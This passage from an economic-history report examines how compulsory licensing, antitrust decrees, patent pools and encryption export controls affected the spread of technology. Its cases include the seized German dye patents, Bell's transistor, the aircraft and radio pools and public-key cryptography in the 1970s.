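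After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in each licensed field, relative to unlicensed fields. This was a 28 per cent increase on the pre-war and wartime average of 10.77. The published version, *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation* (2017), reports the same percentage. Some of the additional patents may have been minor ones that firms took out to obstruct rivals. The increase was 17 per cent among more valuable patents, those whose owners had paid rising annual fees to keep them for at least five years.

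Baten and colleagues favour competition as the explanation. Firms new to a licensed field produced 39 per cent of the German firms' patents there after 1918, and the increase was largest in fields that a few firms had previously dominated. Established firms, facing new rivals at home and in America, may have invented more to stay ahead.

Azo dyes are an exception. No field had more licensed patents, yet German patenting in it fell from about 29 patents a year to 24. Baten and colleagues point to the dye industry's excess capacity after the war, when demand for military chemicals collapsed. The increase in German patenting elsewhere may also overstate the seizure's effect, because German firms had probably sought American patents in their most promising fields, which might have grown faster anyway. It is safer to conclude that the seizure did not noticeably reduce German invention than that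 it caused all of the increase.

German firms also lost only their American patent rights, and they could reasonably see the seizure as a one-off caused by the war. Baten and colleagues warn that firms might invest less if they expected governments to keep seizing patents.

### What replaced the German monopoly

The licences were open to any American firm on equal terms, but using them was expensive. A company had to pay chemists for years before its dyes were good enough to sell at a profit, and even Du Pont cut its dye research team from 565 people to 217 during the recession of 1920. Large companies could bear these costs more easily. Du Pont took 234 licences. Another leading producer, the National Aniline & Chemical Company, had combined several dye makers and their suppliers in 1917, before the Foundation existed. So the policy mostly strengthened a few large American companies, although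 hundreds of smaller firms also used the patents.

Tariffs protected them all. Congress imposed a five-year tariff in 1916, then duties on chemical imports of nearly 30 per cent in 1922 and 36 per cent in 1930. Even so, German firms were competing in the American market again by 1921. German inventors received 259 American patents in the chemical classes in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930.

The German chemical industry became more concentrated. In 1925 six of its largest companies combined as I.G. Farben "to control the excesses of competition", according to the US National Archives. The combine employed about a third of the German chemical workforce and divided products among its members, with Bayer becoming its main producer of azo dyes. New foreign producers may have added to the pressure to merge, but the American seizure was not the main cause. German dye companies had been forming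 cartels, or agreements to limit competition, since before the war, and in 1919 Garvan was already complaining of a single "monster cartel".

I.G. Farben soon set up an American affiliate, which Time described as a German chemical "invasion". It also made cartel agreements with leading producers in Britain, France, Italy and Japan, and with Du Pont, Dow and Standard Oil in the United States. American buyers no longer depended on one country for dyes and drugs, but some potential competitors for their business were co-operating instead.

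Palmer had hoped that keeping Germany out of foreign markets would help prevent another war. But the United States had seized only the German companies' patents and American subsidiaries. The companies kept their factories on the Rhine, and I.G. Farben later made synthetic fuel and rubber for Hitler's armies.

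## Bell's transistor and the 1956 order to license its patents

In 1956 the US government opened up another large set of patents, this time through an antitrust case against an American company, the Bell System. By then Bell had spent several years teaching other companies to make its most important invention, the transistor.

### The telephone monopoly and its laboratory

The Bell System was a group of companies under American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T). Its operating companies controlled 98 per cent of long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85 per cent of local ones. They bought their equipment from another company in the group, Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90 per cent of American telecommunications equipment. Bell Laboratories, the group's research arm, employed about 1 per cent of all American scientists and engineers in 1950, as Watzinger, Fackler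 and colleagues (2017) report in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*.

In 1947 the Bell physicists John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented the transistor, a small semiconductor device that can amplify an electric current or switch it on and off. Vacuum tubes already did both jobs, but they were large and often burned out. Transistors were smaller and more reliable, and they made it practical to build devices that would have been too bulky or expensive with tubes, such as pocket radios and compact computers. By 1962 almost all new American systems for airborne navigation, bombing and fire control used transistors. Bell and the armed forces saw at once that the invention was important, though nobody in the early 1950s could have foreseen microchips with billions of transistors.

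### Why Bell taught other companies

In January 1949, six months after Bell announced the transistor, the Justice Department sued to break up the company. It accused Bell of monopolising telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license its patents. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies.

*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) cites historians who think the lawsuit made Bell's managers generous in licensing the transistor. High prices for licences would have drawn attention to Bell's market power. Some of Bell's engineers, including Jack Morton, who led the effort to produce transistors in quantity, favoured sharing the technology because they expected Bell to learn from other companies' improvements. Bell's staff gave the same reason in internal memos, but they wrote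 those about a decade later, when they already knew how well things had turned out.

Bell shared the transistor largely to protect its telephone monopoly, and the government, which was suing Bell, wanted to open up the market for telephones. The transistor spread as a by-product of that dispute, not because either side feared that one company would dominate semiconductors.

Bell held its first symposium in September 1951 for people working on military uses of the transistor, including the armed forces' own technical and purchasing staff. In April 1952 it held a nine-day course for more than 100 representatives of about 40 companies, some of them from western Europe. Bell's staff explained how transistors worked and how to make them, and showed the visitors around Western Electric's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. More than 30 companies took a licence. Each paid a non-refundable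 $25,000 advance on royalties, about $245,000 in 2021 money. The royalty was 5 per cent of a transistor's selling price in 1950 and 2 per cent from 1953. Bell charged no royalty on transistors for hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work with the deaf.

Bell's licensees received the know-how as well as permission to use the patents, along with books of the course material that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". The buyers of Germany's confiscated chemical patents had received little of the know-how they needed.

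### Teaching compared with cheap patents

Nagler and colleagues tried to measure the effect of all this by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's transistor patents, since an inventor who builds on an earlier patent normally has to cite it. They compared 72 of the transistor patents with patents from other companies that came out in the same year, belonged to the same technical class and had received the same number of citations before 1952. The two groups had similar citation rates until the symposium. Afterwards, the transistor patents were cited about 135 per cent more often, on average, than the comparison patents.

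Companies that had sent people to either symposium increased their citations by about six times the normal level. But few companies had attended, and those that hadn't accounted for two-thirds of the total increase. About 60 per cent of the increase came from companies that had neither attended nor held one of the original licences. Teaching in person therefore seems to have helped a lot, but many inventors managed with the patents and the books. The comparison may also overstate the value of the symposia, because the companies that went were probably the ones most interested in transistors anyway. In the version they published in 2022, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger give both the symposia and the licences an important role.

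The effect of lower royalties is harder to assess. The 1956 settlement cut them to zero, and because citations rose no further, Nagler and colleagues conclude that access to the patents mattered more than their price. But Bell had already cut the royalty from 5 to 2 per cent in 1953, when the licences were new. The effect of that larger cut is hard to separate from the effect of access, and the 1956 settlement shows only that going from 2 per cent to zero made little difference.

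The figure of 135 per cent is also uncertain because it depends on a comparison with similar patents, and no other patent of the period closely resembles those on the transistor. In their 2017 paper, Watzinger and colleagues used a broader set of 204 transistor-related patents and found an increase of 52 per cent. Another test avoids the need for similar patents by comparing how often different industries cited the same transistor patents. Citations from outside telecommunications jumped after the symposia, while those from inside it hardly changed. Nagler and colleagues also admit that they can't tell whether the licences produced more inventions or only earlier ones. For instance, they think somebody else would probably have thought of putting several transistors on one chip eventually.

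### The 1956 settlement

On 24 January 1956 the government and Bell ended the lawsuit with a *consent decree*, a court-approved settlement. Bell had to license every patent it already held, free of royalty, to any applicant except three large electrical companies that already exchanged patents with it. The decree covered 7,820 patents, 1.3 per cent of those in force in the United States. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. It kept Western Electric but could no longer enter any business except telecommunications, so it could not compete with its transistor licensees to supply makers of radios and computers.

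Bell escaped a breakup partly because of its military work. It ran the Sandia laboratory, one of the main centres for developing nuclear weapons, and in 1952 the Defense Department helped it get the case frozen for the Korean War. Once Dwight Eisenhower became president, Bell pressed the government to drop the case. Stanley Barnes, the new head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as he could, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The attorney general invited Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In 1954 Bell offered to license its patents for reasonable royalties. The final decree went further, making the existing patents free and keeping Bell out of other businesses.

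The order to license grew out of a milder proposal from Bell itself. Barnes had said that licensing at reasonable rates was "only good window dressing", because Western Electric was too far ahead for rivals to catch up. But he thought confining Bell to a regulated industry would be enough to protect customers. Investors seem to have thought the deal was good for Bell. AT&T's shares gained about 11 per cent relative to other leading companies in early 1954, as a settlement began to take shape inside the government. In 1959 a congressional committee called the decree "devoid of merit".

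### What other firms did with the free patents

Watzinger and colleagues studied Bell patents published before 1949, because Bell could not have changed them in response to the lawsuit. They matched 4,533 of these to 70,180 patents from other companies by year, technical class and earlier citations. Inventors still had to cite a Bell patent after it became free, so citations remained a usable measure.

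Between 1949 and 1954 other companies cited Bell's patents and the control patents about equally often. From 1955 to 1960 they cited the average Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, compared with the 0.115 expected from the control patents. This 17 per cent rise in follow-on invention over roughly five years is the study's main result. It means about 1,000 extra citations if the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents. Watzinger and colleagues value the extra patents at $5.7 billion. This is an upper limit because it assumes that none of these inventions would have existed without the free licences.

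Young and small inventors gained most. Watzinger and colleagues counted a company or individual as young and small if its first patent was less than ten years old when it cited Bell and it had fewer than ten patents before 1949. This group's citations of Bell patents rose by 32 per cent, and everyone else's by about 6 per cent. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in exchange. New firms had few patents to offer, which put them at a disadvantage to large companies until the licences became free.

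Citations to Bell's patents did not rise among the three electrical companies outside the decree and a fourth company that already shared patents with Bell. Together, these four companies accounted for 12 per cent of all citations to Bell's patents. If growth in Bell's technical fields explained the increase elsewhere, they should have cited Bell more as well. Former Bell employees and their co-inventors do not explain the increase either, since it came from people with no connection to the company.

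The size of the effect varies between versions of the research. An earlier version, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the rise in citations at 7 per cent and also found that young and small firms were responsible. The abstract of the final article, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) under the same title as the 2017 paper, reports a "lasting increase in innovation" outside telecommunications. The American Economic Association's summary of that article, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), raises the maximum value slightly, to $5.8 billion, and says that citations to the Bell patents and the control patents diverged in 1956 instead of 1955. The later date helps the argument, because the 2017 paper had to explain why firms reacted a year early and suggested that they had heard a settlement was coming.

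The 2017 paper also found a longer-lasting effect. Patenting rose by about 25 per cent more in narrow technical fields with a free Bell patent than in those without one, and the gap kept growing after the patents expired. This is weaker evidence than the citations, because the fields with Bell patents were already much busier and the extra growth started in 1953, before anyone could use the patents for free. Transistor licences might explain the early start, but the increase remains when Watzinger and colleagues leave out computer patents.

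Losing its royalties did not noticeably discourage Bell from doing research. It built on its own older patents slightly less than before, but the increase among other companies was larger. Its research spending stayed at about the same share of revenue and shifted towards telecommunications, its only remaining business. Most companies might react more strongly. Bell depended less on royalties than a company facing competitors would, because it was a regulated monopoly that could earn a return on what it invested.

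### Why the licences did not open the telephone market

The government had sued to bring competition to telephone equipment, but that industry hardly benefited. About 42 per cent of Bell's patents were most likely to be useful in that industry, yet nearly all the additional citations came from patents in unrelated fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. Small firms, which had responded strongly elsewhere, showed no clear gain in telecommunications.

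The obvious customers for another company's telephones were the Bell operating companies, but they bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. One witness told Congress that it was "rather a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market to sell in. Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, notes that AT&T's monopoly covered all attachments until 1956. Even the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call, had to go to court over it.

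Watzinger and colleagues checked whether there was less left to invent in telephones and found no sign of it, since Bell's own patenting in the field did not slow.

Better evidence came in 1984, when a second antitrust case broke up the Bell System. The new local telephone companies were independent of Western Electric and could buy from anyone. Western Electric's share of the equipment bought by the companies of the former system fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. American patenting in the Bell technologies rose by 19 per cent relative to the others, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 per cent. Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter, but its number of important patents did not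 fall.

The comparison is imperfect because the breakup came nearly 30 years after the first decree, and by then the technology was different and regulators had already forced Bell to connect some competitors. Still, inventors responded to the patents in markets where they could reach customers, and in telephone equipment that happened only after Bell lost control of the customers. A free patent is of little use to a competitor if the company that held it still controls something else the competitor needs, such as a telephone network or, for AI, the compute to run a model.

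### Where the transistor went

Several companies that licensed Bell's transistor patents soon became more important in semiconductors than Bell. Texas Instruments, then small, hired the Bell researcher Gordon Teal in the early 1950s to make transistors in quantity. Centralab, another licensee, sent the engineer Jack Kilby to Bell's course, and Kilby later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one chip. Shockley left Bell to start his own company in California in 1956. Gordon Moore, who worked for him there and later co-founded Intel, called the 1949 lawsuit "one of the most important developments" for the commercial semiconductor industry. He saw a direct connection between Bell's liberal licensing and Teal's and Shockley's decisions to leave.

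In Japan, Masaru Ibuka applied in 1953 for a transistor licence for the struggling young company that became Sony, and received it the following year. By 1957 Sony had brought out a pocket radio that eventually sold more than 1.5 million units, and other Japanese companies built a large electronics industry.

The Soviet Union had no licence and did not need one, because American patents had no force there. Its researchers could read Bell's published work and were making transistors by the early 1950s. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, American engineers who had spied for Moscow in the 1940s, later helped set up the Soviet microelectronics centre at Zelenograd. From the 1960s Soviet factories increasingly copied American chips, but they usually remained years behind, because engineers could learn little from a finished chip about how to make millions of them reliably.

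For at least two decades, spreading the transistor widely probably strengthened the American lead. Most of the early licensees were American, and their engineers could change jobs or start companies without leaving the country. Bell alone might have made good transistors for telephones, but it had little reason to try every other use, and after 1956 the decree kept it out of most of them. Bell also kept inventing, and in 1959 two of its researchers made the MOSFET, the type of transistor that manufacturers have since produced in greater numbers than any other device.

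The strongest argument that sharing the transistor weakened the United States is that Japanese chip makers overtook American ones in worldwide sales in the 1980s, though they fell behind again in the 1990s. The licences helped Sony and others start early, but Bell's two main transistor patents, issued in 1950 and 1951, would have expired by 1968 anyway. By the time Japan took the lead, its companies were competing in memory chips, which did not exist when Sony bought its licence.

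## Patent pools in aircraft and radio

Bell owned the main transistor patents and could license them on its own. In early aviation and radio, several companies held patents that the others needed, and the US government pressed them to share. It wanted aircraft for the First World War and, after the war, a radio company that Britain did not control. Companies in each industry formed a patent pool. Aircraft manufacturers kept competing with one another under their pool, which lasted until 1975, while the radio companies used theirs to divide up the market.

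### The Wrights against Curtiss

Orville and Wilbur Wright kept their aircraft level by twisting the wings in opposite directions. Their 1906 patent covered this mechanism and, they argued, any other with the same effect. Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder, used hinged flaps called ailerons instead, and by 1915 every manufacturer had adopted them. The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909, and Orville won in 1914. Curtiss then took advice from Henry Ford's patent lawyer and made a small change to his controls, which forced the Wright company to start a new case, as Bittlingmayer (1988) recounts in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*.

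The Wright company's successor, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 for each aircraft other firms built, and some paid. Others hesitated to accept government contracts because they feared a lawsuit. In January 1917, three months before the United States entered the war, the secretaries of war and the navy asked the industry to settle. A federal research body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, then proposed a patent pool. Wright-Martin wanted a royalty of 5 per cent and the committee offered 1.25 per cent, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. The committee could promise the manufacturers more orders if they agreed and threaten to take the patents if they refused. Wright-Martin gave way after Congress passed legislation that would have allowed the government to take the patents.

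### How the aircraft pool worked

The Manufacturers Aircraft Association started in July 1917 with eight companies and about 130 patents. A manufacturer paid $1,000 to join and licensed all its patents on aircraft structures, including future ones, to every other member. The agreement did not cover engines or instruments.

Members also paid $200 for every aircraft they built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this, Curtiss $40 and the association $25. Once Wright-Martin had collected $2 million or its patent had expired, Curtiss would receive $175 per aircraft until it had also collected $2 million or its own patent had expired. Newspapers attacked the arrangement as an "aircraft trust", and the association soon halved the royalties. By 1933 members had paid $4.36 million, including $2 million each to the Wright and Curtiss companies.

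Members could use almost all the other patents for free. A new patent earned a royalty only if three arbitrators decided that it was "a radical departure from previous practice" or otherwise deserved one. Between 1929 and 1935 members took 159 patents to arbitration, and the arbitrators refused payment for 87 and granted it for 51. A company could leave the pool, but the patents it had contributed remained in it.

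Bittlingmayer sees the agreement as a solution to the *holdout problem*. Suppose an aircraft can't be built without patents from each of five firms. The last firm to sign can demand nearly all the profit, so every firm wants to be last. The number of separate deals also grows quickly. If 20 firms each need a licence from all the others, they have to negotiate 190 pairwise deals.

He also worked out when a firm would share its patents for free. In one of his examples, a patent's owner collects three-eighths of its value to other firms as royalties, those firms keep three-eighths, and the remaining quarter is lost because the price deters some users. If everyone shares freely, a firm gives up three-eighths of what its patents are worth to others but gains five-eighths of what their patents are worth to it. It benefits if their patents are worth more than 60 per cent as much to it as its own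 are to them (3/8 ÷ 5/8). Most aircraft manufacturers could expect to meet that condition. Wright-Martin and Curtiss owned the most valuable patents and had less to gain from everyone else's, which probably explains why the pool had to pay them.

### Whether the patents had blocked production

*Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, a draft paper on pools of the 1930s, reports that American production rose from 83 aircraft in 1916 to 11,950 in 1918, after the aircraft patent pool began. The United States also entered the war in that period, and the government ordered aircraft by the thousand, so production would have soared even if there had been no aircraft patents. The increase therefore doesn't show that the patent dispute had paralysed American aviation until the government stepped in, as the usual account holds.

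*The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (Katznelson and Howells, 2015) argues that patents had not held back aircraft manufacturers at all, and that government officials invented the claim that they had. The Wrights won their patent case against Curtiss but never stopped him from making aircraft, and he built the leading American aviation business. *Patent Wars Sidebar*, which summarizes their evidence, reports that production, patenting and investment were all rising before 1917.

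Katznelson and Howells think the government used its power as the dominant buyer to get the patents cheaply. In a 2014 summary for Oxford University Press, they point out that the pool cut the Wright royalty to about 1 per cent. In the year of that cut, Congress treated 5 per cent as a fair royalty for a single enemy-owned patent in the Trading with the Enemy Act.

Other scholars also doubt the usual account. Barnett (2016), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, attributes the industry's slow start to causes other than patent law. The historian Tom Crouch accepts that the United States had fallen far behind Europe by 1917, but found "little solid evidence" that the lawsuits were responsible, in a review quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015). Patent Progress, a blog that campaigns for patent reform, defends the usual account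 in *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015) and disputes one of Katznelson and Howells's main claims.

The $1,000 demands and the firms that hesitated over contracts suggest the fear of lawsuits was real, but it probably kept few aircraft from being built. The pool mostly settled how much the government and its suppliers would pay for the patents, and the government had more bargaining power.

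### Invention and prices under the aircraft pool

In 1972 the Justice Department sued the association and 20 companies, claiming that the pool had reduced research, the same harm that critics expect from compulsory licensing. Donald Baker, a department official, said that such a pool was "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others".

Bittlingmayer found little sign that the manufacturers had stopped competing. Douglas's share of the aircraft in American passenger fleets rose from zero in 1932 to 93 per cent in 1944, then fell to 27 per cent in 1965, by which time Boeing had overtaken it. The cost of flying one seat for a mile fell from more than 4 cents in the 1930s to less than 1.5 cents for the jets of the mid-1960s, while cruising speeds rose from under 200 miles an hour to over 500. The pool also covered only a small part of the field, taking in 121 of the 1,548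 new American aerospace patents between 1968 and 1972, or 7.8 per cent.

The pool may still have slowed invention. The armed forces paid for much of the research, and the agreement did not cover jet engines, the largest advance of the period. But the pool clearly did not stop the technology from improving or protect the leading company of the day. The manufacturers gave up the pool under a consent decree in 1975.

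### Keeping radio out of British hands

After the war the US Navy worried about a foreign monopoly in radio. Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables. British Marconi controlled American Marconi, which carried nearly all commercial wireless traffic in the United States, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941). In 1919 British Marconi was trying to buy exclusive rights to the Alexanderson alternator, a General Electric machine that could send powerful, continuous radio waves across an ocean. It offered about $3 million for 24 transmitters, then another $1 million towards their development.

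*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how two naval officers, Commander Stanford Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard, persuaded General Electric to call off the sale. At meetings in New York on 7 and 8 April 1919, Bullard warned the company's directors that the alternator would give Britain a monopoly of world communications, and pleaded for an American monopoly instead. Owen Young, a General Electric director, later recalled Bullard telling him privately that President Wilson wanted the United States to lead in radio because Britain led in shipping.

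General Electric had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and now had nobody to sell it to. The officers suggested that it start its own international radio service. Young thought this would work only if the government granted the company a monopoly. The navy helped draft a charter, but Josephus Daniels, the navy secretary, wanted the government to own the radio industry, and he put off a decision. General Electric went ahead without him, buying the British shares in American Marconi and incorporating the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919.

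RCA took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff. The staff noticed little change except "a different company name on the pay check". RCA's directors had to be American citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 per cent of its shares. Bullard attended its board meetings as the government's representative.

The British threat might not have lasted as long as the navy feared, because vacuum-tube transmitters overtook the alternator within a few years. Vacuum tubes soon became the main source of RCA's power over other American companies.

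### How RCA became the monopolist

The three-element vacuum tube could amplify a weak radio signal, but no American company held all the patents needed to make one. During World War I, manufacturers ignored the problem because the government took responsibility for any infringement, but that protection ended with the war. In January 1920 the navy wrote to General Electric and AT&T, urging them to find a remedy. In July the two companies agreed to license their radio patents to each other and to RCA.

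Westinghouse, General Electric's main rival, tried to build its own international radio business, but found that Young had already made agreements with the foreign companies it needed as partners. It then spent $335,000 on patents, including Edwin Armstrong's for an important receiving circuit, and used them to negotiate its entry into the group in June 1921. United Fruit, which owned part of a radio manufacturer, had joined in March.

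The members of the aircraft pool could all make the same products, but the radio companies divided their business into exclusive fields. Only General Electric and Westinghouse could make receiving sets, in shares of 60 and 40 per cent, and only RCA could sell them. AT&T kept broadcasting transmitters as its field. *Radio Broadcast* reported that the group controlled about 2,000 patents by 1923, citing a Federal Trade Commission study that found "a virtual monopoly in the field of international communication".

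RCA refused to sell tubes to competing radio services, or to shipowners who did not lease or buy its equipment or pay for its maintenance. In December 1920 Hooper complained to Young that a few people at RCA were determined to have a monopoly. Hooper had favoured a monopoly of long-distance radio, but had expected RCA to license its patents freely to good manufacturers. The navy could not hold RCA to that plan because Daniels had never approved the charter. In December 1921 Hooper told Senator Elihu Root that "Monopoly is a very bad thing" because it held back development and kept prices up.

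RCA even worked with British Marconi, the company it had been set up to exclude. In October 1921 the two formed a consortium with the leading French and German companies for radio traffic with South America. The four were equal partners, although the American chairman could veto decisions he thought unfair to a minority. Hooper and Bullard had supported the plan because they thought there was too little traffic for several competing stations.

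Broadcasting then created a mass market that nobody had planned for. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923. RCA could not meet the demand, and many other companies started making sets, some without knowing about the patents. RCA sued them. Its sales of radio sets and parts rose from about $1.5 million in 1921 to about $50 million in 1924. Howeth reports that RCA licensed other reputable manufacturers on fair terms in 1927. But it required them to fit only RCA tubes, until a federal judge ruled that this broke antitrust law, as Time reported in *RPA v. RCA*. By then RCA had about 4,000 patents.

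### The antitrust settlement of 1932

The Justice Department sued the radio companies in spring 1930. They settled on 21 November 1932, still denying that they had broken the law. The federal district court in Delaware issued the consent decree, *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), which ordered General Electric and Westinghouse to dispose of about half their common shares in RCA within three months and the rest within three years. The two companies' representatives had to leave RCA's board, most of them within ten days. The radio companies could keep their patents, but could no longer enforce the exclusive licences or keep one another out of particular businesses.

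The settlement turned partners into potential competitors but left RCA powerful. RCA became a leading manufacturer of both receivers and transmitters, and in early 1941 its subsidiary NBC supplied programmes to 221 radio stations, about a quarter of those licensed in the United States. RCA also kept collecting patents. Time reported that in a second consent decree, in 1958, the company agreed to put about 100 colour television patents into a royalty-free pool and license at least 12,000 others free of charge.

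The navy had succeeded in its first aim, since no foreign company controlled American radio after 1919. But it had fought a British monopoly by gathering the technology into one American company, and the government needed nearly 40 years and two antitrust cases to open up the patents.

### What pools did to invention

The economists Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser have tested whether patent pools lead to more invention, starting with the first American pool, the Sewing Machine Combination of 1856–77. In *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (2010), they found that patenting slowed while the pool was active, especially among its members. They also looked at how many stitches a machine could sew per minute, a measure that doesn't depend on patent-filing habits, and again concluded that the pool had discouraged progress.

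Lampe and Moser (2011), in *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation*, found less invention in the sewing machine pool's own technology and more in its substitutes. Theory had predicted the opposite, and the result surprised them because the pool lowered the licence fee for nine patents that a modern sewing machine needed. But members paid less than outsiders and faced less risk of being sued, and new firms turned to inferior designs that the pool did not cover.

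Lampe and Moser's larger study, *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (2013), covers pools in 20 industries, from Phillips screws to film. The pools formed between 1931 and 1938, when antitrust enforcement was weak. From 1933 to 1935, the National Industrial Recovery Act, part of Roosevelt's New Deal, exempted most American industries from antitrust law. Lampe and Moser collected 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948. They compared 433 narrow technical subclasses that contained a pooled patent with 828 that had none but that patent examiners had listed as related to the pooled inventions.

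Before the pools formed, patenting followed similar trends in the pool subclasses and the related ones. Afterwards, it fell from 2.54 to 2.40 applications a year in the average pool subclass and rose from 2.70 to 2.94 in the average related one. The pool subclasses lost 0.38 applications a year relative to the others (0.14 + 0.24). Lampe and Moser's main calculation also accounts for the number of pooled patents in each subclass. Each pooled patent was associated with about 14 per cent fewer applications. The decline grew from about 9 per cent in the first five years to 17 per cent after that.

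Outsiders filed about 97 per cent of the patents, and the result barely changed when Lampe and Moser removed the pool members' own. The fall was therefore probably not caused mainly by members no longer filing minor patents that they had used to threaten one another, which would have been little evidence of a decline in invention. When Lampe and Moser gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited, the fall was still 11 per cent. Another statistical method put the unweighted fall at about 9 per cent.

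Nearly all of the decline came from technologies where a pool had combined competing firms' patents, which is the best clue to its cause. Those firms had less reason to outdo each other afterwards. Outsiders faced a group that could sue them together, and some pools also divided markets among their members. Kodak and Technicolor had each been working on a cheap way to shoot in colour on a single strip of film, but their work slowed after they pooled their patents in 1934. Kodak brought out such a film soon after consent decrees dissolved the pool in 1948 and 1950, and the share of films made in colour rose from 20 per cent in 1950 to 58 per cent in 1954.

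These pools were probably worse than average. For 13 of the 20, Lampe and Moser found the list of patents in a consent decree, which means the government had taken the pool to court. They left out another 15 pools because they could not find a list. Their study is good evidence of how companies use a pool when nobody is enforcing antitrust law, but weaker evidence about pools in general. They cite a more encouraging case from open-source software, where somewhat more firms entered fields in which IBM had contributed patents to a pool.

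### When a pool spreads a technology

In theory, a pool helps when its patents are complements, meaning that a product needs all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device needs two patents. The device would have 12,000 buyers if the patents were free, and each dollar of royalty would reduce sales by 1,000. Two separate owners, each trying to earn as much as possible, would each charge $4 per device. The total royalty would be $8, 4,000 devices would sell, and the owners would earn $32,000 between them. A pool would charge $6 for both patents, 6,000 devices would sell, and the owners would earn $36,000, so buyers and owners would both be better off.

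If either patent is enough on its own, the two are substitutes, and the same pool would do harm. Separate owners would undercut each other until the royalty was close to zero, but the pool would still charge $6.

The radio and sewing machine pools both contained complementary patents, so complementarity alone is not enough. The price outsiders must pay and the rules on how members may use the patents matter at least as much. An aircraft manufacturer could join for $1,000 and make whatever it liked. A radio manufacturer outside the group could not join on standard terms, and even members had to stay in their own fields. The government also had more influence over the aircraft companies because it was their main customer. RCA sold to the public, and by the early 1920s the navy could do little more than send it letters of complaint.

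The worst pools controlled production as well as patents. Hartford-Empire's glassware pool held more than 600 patents, set production quotas and stopped its licensees from adopting competing technology. After the Supreme Court ruled against it in the 1940s, American companies formed few pools for half a century. In 1995 the Justice Department issued guidelines that allowed pools of complementary patents, and within four years it had approved pools for the MPEG video and DVD standards.

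## The fight over exporting strong encryption

The radio companies could defend their patents because anyone who copied a radio had to build and sell it, and the courts could stop them. Software is much easier to copy. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from leaving the country through *export controls*, laws that forbid sending a listed technology abroad without a government licence. Programmers, academics and a university press spread it anyway, and in January 2000 the government abandoned most of the controls.

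### Two keys instead of one

*Encryption* scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver needed the same secret key, so someone had to deliver it first, perhaps by courier or registered mail. This was practical for an army, but hardly for a shop with many customers. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed *public-key encryption* to avoid this problem. Each person has two linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it.

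The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version, now called RSA. It works because multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. With the toy primes 5 and 11, the public key consists of their product, 55, and the number 3. To send the number 7, the sender cubes it to get 343, divides by 55 and transmits the remainder, 13. The receiver, whose private key is 27, raises 13 to the 27th power and divides by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7. Anyone who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can work out the private key, but no computer of the time could have split a product hundreds of digits long.

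Signals agencies, which intercept and decode foreign communications, had kept strong ciphers almost to themselves until then, partly because few others wanted them. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the market after 1945 was almost entirely military. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who took over the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals agency, in 1977, recalled that the only other early buyers were drug dealers.

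The agencies also kept their own discoveries secret. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out public-key methods by 1974, but Britain did not reveal this until 1997. Since separate groups reached the same idea within a few years of each other, Diffie and Hellman probably made it public years, rather than decades, before someone else would have.

### The warning letter of 1977

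In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineers' institute that had published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing articles on encryption might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) records that he worked for the NSA. Hellman, a professor at Stanford, was due to present work with two students at the institute's symposium that October. The university's lawyer thought the talks were legal, and told him that Stanford would defend him in court but could not go to jail in his place. Hellman gave the talks himself so that his students would not face the legal risk.

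By then the RSA method was public too. Scientific American described it in August 1977, and 7,000 people requested the technical report from MIT. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) adds that the NSA had reviewed and approved the government grant Rivest used to develop RSA, missing the threat because his application was so general.

Inman tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, modeled on the law on atomic secrets, but an internal NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival". He settled for a voluntary system in which researchers showed the NSA their papers before publication. The system lasted about ten years.

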